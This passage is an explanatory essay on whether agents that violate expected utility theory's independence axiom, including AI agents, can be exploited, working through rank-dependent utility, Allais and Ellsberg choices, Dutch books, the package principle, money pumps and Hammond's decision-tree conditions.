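# Coherence and exploitability of AI agents that do not maximise expected utility

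## What does it mean to value gambles non-additively?

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, says that a rational agent (a person, a firm, an AI system) assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Many agents choose differently, because how much they value part of a gamble, or one step of a plan, depends on what comes with it. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether such agents are making a mistake. Critics often argue that they are exploitable, because a trader who knew their preferences could make a series of offers that they would accept one by one and that together guarantee them a loss.

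To judge that charge, we need to know what these agents are doing. The word "non-additive" doesn't make this clear, because it can describe how an agent values bundles of gambles, single gambles or plans. An agent can value bundles in ways that look odd and still conform to expected utility theory.

### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery, or gamble, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A simple one is a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If a lottery L yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u is the agent's utility function, then the expected utility of L is

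EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The utilities come from choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a person who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between those two that the person finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok has utility 3/4. This method assumes that the person values lotteries at their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences make that assumption true.

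### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Write L ≽ M for "the agent likes L at least as much as M", L ~ M for indifference, and pL + (1 − p)N for the compound lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The four axioms, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, are these:

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
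- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p, M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

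All four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have critics. Many people say they would accept no risk of death, however small, for $10, which would violate continuity. Yet the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. The agents at issue here have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, but they violate independence.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) prove the theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step.

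This result is a representation theorem. It shows that an agent obeys the axioms exactly when it can be described as maximising the expectation of some u, whether or not it calculates anything. If an agent breaks an axiom, it follows only that no u represents its preferences. The theorem involves no traders, prices or sequence of offers, so anyone who wants to conclude that violators lose money, or that they are irrational, needs a separate argument for the axioms. Schwarz explicitly notes this gap in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and is attracted to the answer that violators choose badly in certain problems with several stages. That answer is a claim about behaviour over time and needs its own defence.

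### Bundles

Suppose an agent starts with nothing and maximises expected utility, with the utility function u(x) = √x for money. The function is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The coin ticket has expected utility 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is also the utility of $25. So $25 is the ticket's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as the ticket.

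If the agent instead holds two such tickets on two separate coins, it has a one-in-four chance of nothing, an even chance of $100 and a one-in-four chance of $200. The expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 14.14, or about 8.54, and the certainty equivalent is about $72.86. The pair is worth almost three times as much as one ticket because the second ticket sometimes pays when the first has failed, which is when money matters most to this agent.

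Non-additivity of this kind does not violate any axiom of expected utility theory. The theory assigns utilities to whole outcomes and does not require u($200) to be twice u($100). Riskless goods can be non-additive too. Two cups of coffee are worth no more than one to someone who cannot tolerate a second, and a pair of shoes is worth more than the sum of what each shoe is worth alone. So the fact that an agent prices a bundle differently from the sum of its parts is not, by itself, evidence about whether the agent maximises expected utility.

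### Gambles

Expected utility theory can explain a dislike of risk in money only with a concave utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to the theory gives a case in which this explanation looks too narrow. Two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but gives up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. It seems wrong to explain this drinker's choice by the value of the coffee.

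Rank-dependent utility puts it into the treatment of probabilities instead. Order the outcomes of a lottery from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Its value is then

V(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent counts the utility of the worst outcome in full, since it is sure of getting at least that much. It then adds each improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r is convex, with r(p) < p for probabilities between 0 and 1, each improvement gets less weight than the probability of obtaining it. The economist John Quiggin proposed a theory of this form in 1982. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends such preferences as rational, calls her version risk-weighted expected utility.

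We can work out r from an agent's prices if we know its utilities. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) describes Bob, who values every dollar equally, believes that a coin is fair, and will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. For Bob, r(0.5) = 0.1. Someone who took Bob's betting odds for his beliefs would wrongly conclude that he thinks heads has a one-in-ten chance.

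The example agent in all the calculations to come is less extreme than Bob. It has r(p) = p², and its utility is linear in money unless other utilities are stated. It values one coin ticket at r(0.5) × 100 = 0.25 × 100 = 25. For two tickets on separate coins, the chance of getting at least $100 is 3/4 and the chance of getting $200 is 1/4, so the pair is worth

r(0.75) × 100 + r(0.25) × 100 = 56.25 + 6.25 = 62.5

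against 50 for two tickets priced singly.

This agent and the square-root agent would both pay p²x for a ticket that offers a chance p of x dollars and otherwise nothing, but they value the ticket differently. When the chance of $100 falls from a half to a quarter, the square-root agent's expected utility halves, from 5 to 2.5. The example agent's valuation, on its own utility scale, falls to a quarter of what it was, from 25 to 6.25. Unlike the square-root agent, the example agent conflicts with expected utility theory, because its value for a gamble is not a probability-weighted sum of utilities.

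### Plans

A plan's value can also differ from what its steps suggest. Suppose a coin flip pays $100 on heads and, on tails, gives the holder a second flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. As a whole, this is a three-in-four chance of $100, which the example agent values at 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25.

The plan can also be valued backwards, starting with the second flip, which is a coin ticket worth $25 to the agent. Replacing that flip with a sure $25 turns the plan into a coin flip between $100 and $25, worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = $43.75. The agent values the ticket and the sure $25 equally, yet the swap lowers the value of the whole plan by $12.50. This cannot happen to an expected-utility maximiser, because independence guarantees that such a swap leaves the plan's value unchanged. The following are certainty equivalents, in dollars, for the example agent and two expected-utility maximisers.

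| | Expected utility, linear in money | Expected utility, square root of money | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin ticket | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Two tickets on separate coins | 100 | 72.86 | 62.50 |
| Two-flip plan, valued as a whole | 75 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Two-flip plan, valued step by step | 75 | 56.25 | 43.75 |

The two methods do not always disagree. If the first coin paid nothing on heads, the example agent would get 6.25 from both. But an agent that has to plan over many steps must still choose which valuation to act on whenever they differ.

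### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence that people break independence is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version that Neth gives, the first choice is between

- $1 million for certain, and
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing, and
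- a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function yields that pattern. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Then an expected-utility maximiser with these preferences would need both of the following:

First choice: u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, which means 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

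Second choice: 0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, which means 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two lines contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, so no utility function, however concave, can satisfy both. The proof does assume that "nothing" is the same outcome wherever it occurs. If getting nothing after passing up a certain million brings a special regret, one can give that outcome its own, lower utility, and the contradiction goes away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that, with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, one could explain away any violation, and the theory would rule out nothing.

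The example agent shows the Allais pattern without any redescription. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities u₀ = 0, u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 2. In the first choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. In the second, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02, so the agent takes the 10% chance. The exact utilities do not matter much, since any u₅ between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same result if u₀ and u₁ stay fixed. If utility were linear in money, u₅ would be 5 and the agent would choose the chance of $5 million both times, so the pattern would disappear.

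The result arises because a one-point increase in probability adds more weight at some probabilities than at others. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, more than nine times the 0.0021 added by raising it from 10% to 11%.

Let A be $1 million and let B be a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing. Both choices offer an 11% chance of A against an 11% chance of B. Within each choice, the remaining 89% is the same for both options. It is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The example agent prefers B when offered A or B outright, valuing B at about 1.65 and A at 1. It still prefers B when the other 89% is nothing, but it violates independence by switching to A when the other 89% is $1 million.

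### Exploitation

These choices do not yet amount to a loss, because neither lottery the agent picks in the Allais choices is worse than the alternative on every draw. To harm the agent, a trader would have to combine several offers. These might form a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable alone but together guarantee a loss, or a money pump, which is a sequence of trades in which the agent pays for what it could have kept.

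*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets a strict standard for calling such an outcome exploitation. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, and it must have known the whole series of offers in advance. This standard excludes an agent that buys a fair ticket and loses, which is only bad luck, and an agent that loses to a trader with better information, which can happen to anyone.

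A sure loss is also different from a forgone sure gain. Suppose an agent starts with $10. If its choices leave it with $9 however events turn out, when it could have refused every offer, it has suffered a sure loss, and the trader is $1 richer. If its choices leave it with $10 when another available series of choices would have left it with $11 in every case, it has forgone a sure gain, but nobody has taken anything from it. Gustafsson does not accept that the two are equally good proof of irrationality, because in some cases with an infinite series of trades, agents whose preferences are plainly rational can also end up with less than another series of choices would have given them. If that were enough to show that an agent is irrational, expected-utility maximisers would be irrational too.

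## Can an agent be exploited because it prices a bundle differently from its parts?

The Dutch book argument was originally about belief, not attitudes to risk. In the 1920s and 1930s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti each proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the prices at which they would bet on it. Someone who regards $60 as the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 if it rains believes in rain to degree 0.6. Both men argued that these degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a bettor could guarantee that a person loses money by combining bets at that person's own prices. If this reasoning is sound, any agent whose price for a pair of bets differs from the sum of its prices for the two separately is vulnerable to a guaranteed loss, whatever the reason for the difference.

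### De Finetti's theorem

Pruss (2014) describes someone who believes both a proposition and its denial to degree 0.6. This person will pay $5.50 for a ticket that wins $10 if the proposition is true, and another $5.50 for a ticket that wins $10 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $11 and always pay $10, so the person loses $1.

The laws of probability require that no degree of belief be negative, that a logical truth get degree 1, and that degrees of belief be additive. Additivity means that if two propositions cannot both be true, the degree of belief that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem that if an agent's betting prices break any of these laws, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a net loss to one side. Conversely, if the prices obey the laws, no finite set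 of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs both halves, because if everyone were open to a sure loss, the danger would give nobody a reason to obey the laws.

A trader can exploit an agent whose prices violate additivity with a few simple trades. Suppose a die is to be rolled, and the agent's fair prices for tickets that pay $100 are $20 for a five, $20 for a six and $30 for "five or six". The trader sells the agent the first two tickets for $40 and buys the third from it for $30. The payoffs cancel, so the agent loses $10 whatever the roll.

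| Die shows | Agent's tickets on five and on six pay | Agent pays out on "five or six" | Prices, net | Result for agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | +100 | −100 | −40 + 30 | −10 |
| Six | +100 | −100 | −40 + 30 | −10 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | −40 + 30 | −10 |

If the agent's price for "five or six" were $50 instead, the trader would reverse all three trades and again make $10.

De Finetti's own proof was geometrical, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents it in a form that also gives the size of the loss. Suppose an agent's fair price for a $1 ticket is 70 cents on heads and 70 cents on tails, which we can plot as the point (0.7, 0.7). The tickets are worth (1, 0) if the coin lands heads and (0, 1) if it lands tails. Prices obey the laws of probability exactly when their point lies on the line between these two. The nearest point on that line is (0.5, 0.5). Each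 of the agent's prices is 0.2 higher than that, so the trader sells the agent 0.2 of each ticket. The agent pays 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 28 cents and gets back 20 cents either way, a sure loss of 8 cents. The same construction works for any number of propositions.

### The package principle

In the die example, the agent accepted each trade at its own price, but the example didn't specify what it would pay for the tickets on five and six together. The argument gets that price from the package principle, which assumes that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately.

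Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows exactly where the principle enters. Writing V for the agent's valuation, the argument needs two equalities:

V(five) + V(six) = V(five and six, held together) = V(five or six)

The second is hard to deny, because the pair of tickets and the single combined ticket pay the same amount however the die lands. The first is the package principle, and no rule of consistency requires it. The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in a 1986 article, *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps*. An agent that sees the bets together can value both the pair and the combined ticket at $30, and decline to pay $40 for the pair. Its prices for the single tickets still break additivity, but the agent loses nothing.

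There are ordinary reasons for valuing a pair in this way. In Armendt's example, a traveller has $2, a bus costs $1 and a cab, which the traveller would prefer, costs $6. The traveller will risk $1 for a chance to win $6 if a die lands on six, and would take the same bet on five, but won't take both because losing both means walking home. Here, the value of what one bet pays depends on the outcome of the other. Hájek adds a case in which placing one bet affects the chances of winning another. Someone may be confident that the Labour party will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but if she hates his betting on politics, betting on Labour makes a bet on her mood worse.

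*Dutch books* (Diecidue and Wakker 2002) shows how much the Dutch book argument depends on the package principle. It defines a book as a list of preferences in which the chosen gambles together pay less in every possible case than the rejected ones would have. Assuming that the agent can rank all gambles consistently and has a fair price for each, Diecidue and Wakker prove that no book against it exists if and only if it maximises expected value for some set of probabilities. The absence of books is also equivalent to two simpler conditions together. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that the agent prefers a gamble that pays more in every case. The second is that if it likes f at least as much as g, it also likes f plus h at least as much as g plus h, for any gamble h. Like Schick, Diecidue and Wakker regard the second condition as the essence of the argument. The theorem assumes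 this condition, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects the condition for gambles.

The condition applies to payoffs measured in units of value. When payoffs are in dollars, an expected-utility maximiser with a curved utility function violates it too, and most defenders of the argument don't want to call that agent irrational.

### An agent that overpays

An agent with utility linear in money and r(p) = √p is optimistic, giving each improvement more weight than its probability. It values a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads at √0.5 × 100, or $70.71, and values a ticket that pays $100 on tails at the same amount. If a trader offers it each ticket for $70 and it prices each without considering the other, it buys both, paying $140 for a certain $100 and losing $40.

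Now suppose that the agent compares whole holdings. Once it has the heads ticket, its holdings are worth $70.71 to it. Adding the tails ticket would guarantee it $100, so the second ticket is worth 100 − 70.71 = $29.29 to it, and it declines to pay $70. It is left with one bet that will gain it $30 or lose it $70, which has a negative expected value but is not a sure loss. If the trader offers both tickets at once for $140, the agent refuses because it would be paying $140 for a certain $100.

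Roulette players show a milder form of the same optimism. A wheel has 37 numbers, and a $1 bet on the right one returns $36. Diecidue and Wakker point out that someone who prefers each of these bets to not betting has preferences that form a book, because all 37 bets cost $37 and return $36. For the optimistic agent, a bet on one number is worth √(1/37) × 36, or about $5.92. If it takes account of the bets it has already placed, each further number is worth less than the last. It will pay $1 for the ninth number, which is worth $1.02, but not for the tenth, which is worth 96 cents.

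### An agent that holds back

The example agent, with r(p) = p², errs in the opposite direction, if at all. Starting with no bets, it pays at most $25 for a $100 ticket on heads. It wants at least $75 to issue such a ticket, which would make it owe $100 if the coin lands heads. At that price it would lose $25 on heads and gain $75 on tails, which it values at −25 + 0.25 × 100 = 0. Buying a ticket on tails for $25 gives it the same position, so its lowest price for issuing a heads ticket and its highest price for buying a tails ticket always add up to $100.

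The trader's first trick doesn't work on this agent. If the agent buys both tickets at $25, it pays $50 for a certain $100, and if it issues both at $75, it collects $150 and pays out $100. If it starts from a riskless position, no set of bets that it would accept singly can guarantee it a loss. When r is convex, a bundle is worth at least the sum of its members' separate values. A bundle of acceptable bets is therefore worth at least zero to the agent, so it can't be a sure loss, which would be worth less than zero.

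But judging bets one at a time can still cost the agent money. Suppose a trader offers it both tickets at $30 each. It values each ticket alone at $25, so it turns both down and misses a sure gain of $40, because the two tickets together cost $60 and pay $100. It would have accepted if the trader had offered the pair as one deal.

It can even suffer a sure loss if it already owns both tickets and ignores one while pricing the other. An agent that owns only a heads ticket is right, given its preferences, to sell it for anything above $25. If it owns both tickets and applies the same price to each, it will sell them for $30 apiece and turn a certain $100 into $60. If it considered both tickets together, it would keep them, because selling the first would leave it with $30 and a tails ticket, which it values at $55 in total.

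### Betting prices and non-additive belief

The standard argument usually assumes, as Hájek notes, that an agent's highest buying price is also its lowest selling price, which rules out the gap between $25 and $75. If the example agent had to sell tickets at $25 as well as buy them at that price, a trader could buy one on heads and one on tails for $50 and collect $100. An agent avoids this loss if it may set a lower price for buying than for selling and refuse every trade at prices in between.

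Inferring the example agent's beliefs from its buying prices would suggest that it believes in heads to degree 0.25, in tails to degree 0.25, and in "heads or tails" to degree 1. Economists call such a non-additive assignment a capacity. A capacity gives 0 to the impossible and 1 to the certain, and it never gives an event a smaller number than another event it includes, but the numbers for mutually exclusive events need not add up to the number for their combination. As with Bob's 10 cents for a $1 coin ticket, though, the capacity reflects how the agent weighs chances, not what it believes about the coin.

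In other cases the belief itself seems to be non-additive. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known ones in 1961. In Diecidue and Wakker's version, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black from the known urn than on black from the unknown one, and likewise for red. They often keep this preference even when the bet on the unknown urn pays slightly more. Suppose, then, that someone prefers a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the known urn is black to one that pays $101 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is black, and has the same preference for red.

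An expected-value maximiser can't have both preferences. It would need

100 × P(known black) > 101 × P(unknown black)

100 × P(known red) > 101 × P(unknown red)

The probabilities of black and red add up to 1 for each urn, so adding the two lines gives 100 > 101. The same sum gives the book against the agent, because the two chosen bets together pay $100 whatever balls are drawn, and the two rejected bets would have paid $101. A capacity that gives 0.5 to each colour from the known urn and 0.4 to each colour from the unknown urn fits both choices, since each known-urn bet is then worth $50 and each unknown-urn bet $40.40. With the same capacity, an agent that evaluates the two bets on each urn together takes the $101, because betting on both colours from the unknown urn pays that amount whatever the proportions are.

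The loss in this case, as with the example agent's two $30 tickets, is a forgone gain, and it comes from hedging. One ticket pays when the other fails, so together they remove a risk that each has alone. Diecidue and Wakker argue that only books built without hedges are a sign of a mistake. They test for hedges by checking whether the gambles are comonotonic, which means that whenever one gamble pays more in one case than in another, none of the others pays less. Tickets on "six" and on "five or six" are comonotonic, and the example agent prices them additively, at $2.78 and $11.11 singly and $13.89 together. Tickets on "five" and on "six" are not comonotonic, and the agent pays $11.11 for the pair but only $2.78 for each alone.

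Diecidue and Wakker consider an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and a fair price for every gamble, with payoffs in units of utility. They prove that no comonotonic book can be made against such an agent if and only if it values gambles by the rank-dependent formula, with a capacity in place of r. This gives non-additive agents their own coherence theorem, but it doesn't show that their preferences are wise. Diecidue and Wakker themselves think rank-dependent utility is mainly useful for describing what people do.

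### Valuing one thing in two ways

Armendt defends the Dutch book argument by claiming that the sure loss only dramatises a fault the agent already has. The fault is "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving one thing two different values at the same time and letting both guide choice. Armendt finds the idea in Ramsey, who called it absurd for a choice to depend on how someone presents the options. A trader can exploit the fault by selling the thing to the agent under one description and buying it back for less under the other. Critics often object that cunning bookmakers are rare and that anyone can refuse to bet, but on Armendt's view the agent has the fault even if no one loses money.

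This is a good account of what would be wrong with the optimistic agent if it valued a pair of tickets at $141 when pricing them one by one and at $100 when pricing them together. But an agent that gives the pair one value, however the trader describes it, does not make that mistake. Hájek observes that those who reject the package principle deny any double-think.

Armendt tries to narrow the objection. He first sets aside the idea that accepting one bet changes the price of the next, because the argument concerns values that an agent holds at a single time. He then proposes to state payoffs in units of value instead of dollars, which deals with the bus fare example. Someone might still object that the risk of losing two bets at once is more than twice as bad as the risk of losing one. Armendt answers that such a person should also refuse to double the stakes on a single bet at the same odds,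 and so should have rejected the argument's earlier assumption that degrees of belief do not vary with the size of the stakes.

That answer works against the traveller but not against rank-dependent agents. The optimistic agent values a $200 ticket on heads at $141.42, exactly twice its value for a $100 ticket. Its odds stay the same at every stake, but it still values a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails together at less than the sum of their separate values. This non-additivity comes from how it weights probabilities, and changing the stakes doesn't reveal that.

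Armendt admits that his case is weaker against agents who value a bundle more than its parts. He suggests that the reason for such a valuation would have to be the increased chance of winning, and nothing else that the Dutch book argument assumes rules this out. The example agent values bundles this way for exactly that reason. Armendt then replies that the objection is weak unless someone makes a good case that such valuations are widespread. The Ellsberg choices are common enough to cast doubt on that reply.

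A defender could appeal directly to expected utility theory instead of bets, since values in that theory are additive in the required sense. But Armendt warns that this may only move the problem to the theory's axioms. The additivity has to come from them, and a critic can say they were chosen to produce it. Armendt quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who wrote of one axiom in his own theory, "The axiom is there because we need it". An agent that violates independence has already rejected an axiom of this kind.

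Hájek has raised a different problem, about sure gains. An agent that will both buy and sell $100 tickets on heads and on tails at $70 each loses $40 if a trader sells it both tickets, but gains $40 if a trader buys both from it. If openness to a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, then openness to a sure gain looks like a reason to break them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mirror-image argument the "Czech Book Argument" and reports Hájek's own repair, which is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. An agent that obeys the laws can then also make a sure gain, for example by buying both tickets at $30 each, so sure gains no longer count in favour of breaking them. The repair restores the asymmetry between sure losses and sure gains that the original argument needs, but it does not address the package principle.

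The philosopher Patrick Maher also rejects the package principle. Hájek reports that Maher, discussing bets spread over time, distinguished accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act, one that does worse in every case than some available alternative. On Maher's view, only the second is irrational. In the coin example, suppose an expected-value maximiser has somehow ended up with a heads ticket that cost it $70. It will gain $30 or lose $70, an average loss of $20. If a trader then offers it the tails ticket for $45, it should accept. It will have paid $115 for a certain $100, a sure loss of $15, but that is $5 better on average than refusing. Buying the tails ticket isn't dominated, because refusing it would turn out worse if the coin landed tails, so any mistake was in the earlier purchase of the heads ticket.

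### Evaluating the whole portfolio

An agent can protect itself from Dutch books by accepting a trade only if the trade does not lower the value it assigns to everything it holds. If it follows this rule through any number of trades, all made before any of the uncertainty is resolved, it values its final holding at least as much as its initial one. If the trades had guaranteed a loss, the final holding would pay less than the initial one in every possible case, and any agent that prefers more money to less would value it lower. The trades therefore can't have guaranteed a loss. The proof does not assume independence or additivity, and it holds even if the trader hides the later offers. Pruss (2019) proves a related result for a single wager, where the agent's degrees of belief may break the laws of probability, as long as it never gives a proposition a higher degree of belief than something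 that follows from it.

The rule does not guarantee that the agent will take every sure gain. Pruss (2020), in *A problem for Level Set Integrals*, describes an agent that values bets on a coin just as the example agent does. It first chooses between a certain $1 and a bet that pays $3 on heads, and then between another certain $1 and a bet that pays $3 on tails. It values the first bet at 75 cents, so it takes the dollar. Already holding that dollar, it values the second bet at 75 cents too, so it takes the second dollar. It ends up with $2, although the two bets together would have paid $3 however the coin landed. Counting its earlier choice did not help, because the agent had declined the first bet before it was offered the second, which would have hedged it.

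If the agent knows about both choices in advance, the problem disappears. It values the two bets together at $3, the two certain dollars at $2, and each of the two mixed plans at $1.75. It therefore takes the bet on heads first, and when the second choice arrives, it still wants the bet on tails. Pruss compares the agent to a chess player who gives up a knight to take a rook on the next move.

If offers do not depend on what an agent chooses, an agent that maximises the expected value of money can judge each offer separately, without knowing what is coming, and no other series of choices would have left it with more money in every case. Pruss wonders how much this advantage matters, since offers in real life usually do depend on earlier choices. Not all expected-utility maximisers have this advantage. If the square-root agent again starts with nothing, but the prize on each bet is $2.20 instead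 of $3, it values the first bet at about 0.74 units of utility and the certain dollar at 1, so it takes the dollar. At the second choice, two certain dollars are worth 1.41 and a dollar plus the bet on tails is worth 1.39, so it takes the dollar again. Although it has violated none of the axioms, it ends up with $2 when taking both bets would have given it $2.20 for certain.

So a Dutch book made of bets that are all in place before the coin lands gives no reason to think that violating independence is itself a mistake. It does show that an agent should not offer to take any number of bets at the price it would accept for one. But the proof that the agent can avoid exploitation assumes that its valuation of each holding stays fixed, and that valuation can change if the agent learns something between trades.

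## Can an agent that violates independence be led to a sure loss step by step?

A trader can use the Allais choices to exploit an agent that learns something between trades. For example, an agent might prefer B, a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, to A, a certain $1 million, but prefer A when it has only an 11% chance of getting the option it chose and otherwise gets $1 million. The trader can profit from both preferences by running this gamble in two stages.

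### The Allais choices in two stages

The decision tree starts with a draw:

- With probability 0.89, the agent gets $1 million and there is nothing to choose.
- With probability 0.11, the agent reaches a choice point, where it can take A or B.

Before the draw, choosing between a plan to take A and a plan to take B is the same as the first Allais choice. With the same utilities as before (0, 1 and 2), the agent values the safe plan, A, at 1 and the risky plan, B, at 0.9901, so it prefers A. If it reaches the choice point, it still values A at 1 but now values B at about 1.653, so it prefers B.

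An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities doesn't change its mind. At the choice point, it values B 0.818 more than A. Before the draw, it values the plan with B 0.11 × 0.818 = 0.09 more than the plan with A, which is a smaller difference in the same direction.

Suppose the example agent is naive, meaning that it follows its present preferences without predicting its later choices. It starts with the risky plan. For simplicity, assume that every $10,000 it pays in fees lowers its utility by 0.01, whatever it wins. Before the draw, a trader offers to switch it to the safe plan for $5,000. The agent values the safe plan less the fee at 0.995 and the risky plan at 0.9901, so it pays. (It would have paid up to $9,900.) If it then reaches the choice point, the trader offers it B in exchange for A and another $5,000. The agent values B less both fees at about 1.643 and keeping A at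 0.995, so it pays again.

| Result of the draws | Chance | If the agent never trades | After the trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice point | 89% | $1,000,000 | $995,000 |
| Choice point, B wins | 10% | $5,000,000 | $4,990,000 |
| Choice point, B loses | 1% | $0 | −$10,000 |

In every case the agent ends up with what it would have had anyway, less one or two fees. This happens even if the trader announces both offers in advance. The agent values refusing the first offer at 0.9901, accepting only the first at 0.995, and accepting both at 0.985. It therefore plans to accept only the first, but at the choice point it accepts the second as well. So it can know everything about the trader and still lose money, because it fails to predict its own behaviour.

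### Which violations lead to which pumps

Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, proves a general result about this kind of exploitation and distinguishes two kinds of pump. In a strong money pump, the agent is back exactly where it started before any lottery pays out, so the trader can repeat the pump at once. A weak money pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, less the fees, but only after some lotteries have paid out.

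*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example of a money pump. An academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 a year to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can collect $60 over three changes, return the academic to the original contract, and start again.

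Armstrong shows that an agent with complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. If they are transitive, it is immune to weak pumps if and only if they satisfy independence. The example agent gives every gamble a single number, so its preferences are transitive and nobody can exploit it the way the dean exploits the academic. The Allais pump is a weak pump, and the trader needs a new draw each time.

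The proof for weak pumps starts with an agent that satisfies independence and exchanges one lottery for another that it prefers. At least one result of the draw must leave it with something it strictly prefers to what the old lottery would have given it. It won't trade back after that result, so the trader can't be sure of returning it to its original position. An agent that violates independence prefers some mixture to another, although it likes no part of the first better than the corresponding part of the second. The trader charges it for moving from the second mixture to the first, waits for the draw, and then offers back the corresponding part of the second. In the Allais case, the parts that differ are A and B, and the other 89% is $1 million in both mixtures.

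This theorem applies to agents that judge each trade separately. Armstrong notes that an agent that violates independence can also look ahead, notice that someone is trying to pump it, and compensate. If the example agent foresees that it will accept the second offer, it values accepting the first at 0.985, which is less than the 0.9901 it already has, so it declines. Armstrong's result therefore doesn't show that every agent that violates independence will lose money, and showing that agents with foresight can be exploited requires a different money pump.

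### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond argued for independence without using a trader. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the axiom from conditions on behaviour in decision trees, and Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restated the result for trees with known probabilities. He considers a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice point, and requires three things of it:

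- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every possible finite decision tree.
- Consistency: at any choice point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the remaining part of the tree were the whole problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same set of lotteries attainable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.

Hammond's consistency condition is a form of separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. Other writers often call that principle "consequentialism", but Hammond uses the word for the third condition, which says that the shape of the decision tree doesn't matter.

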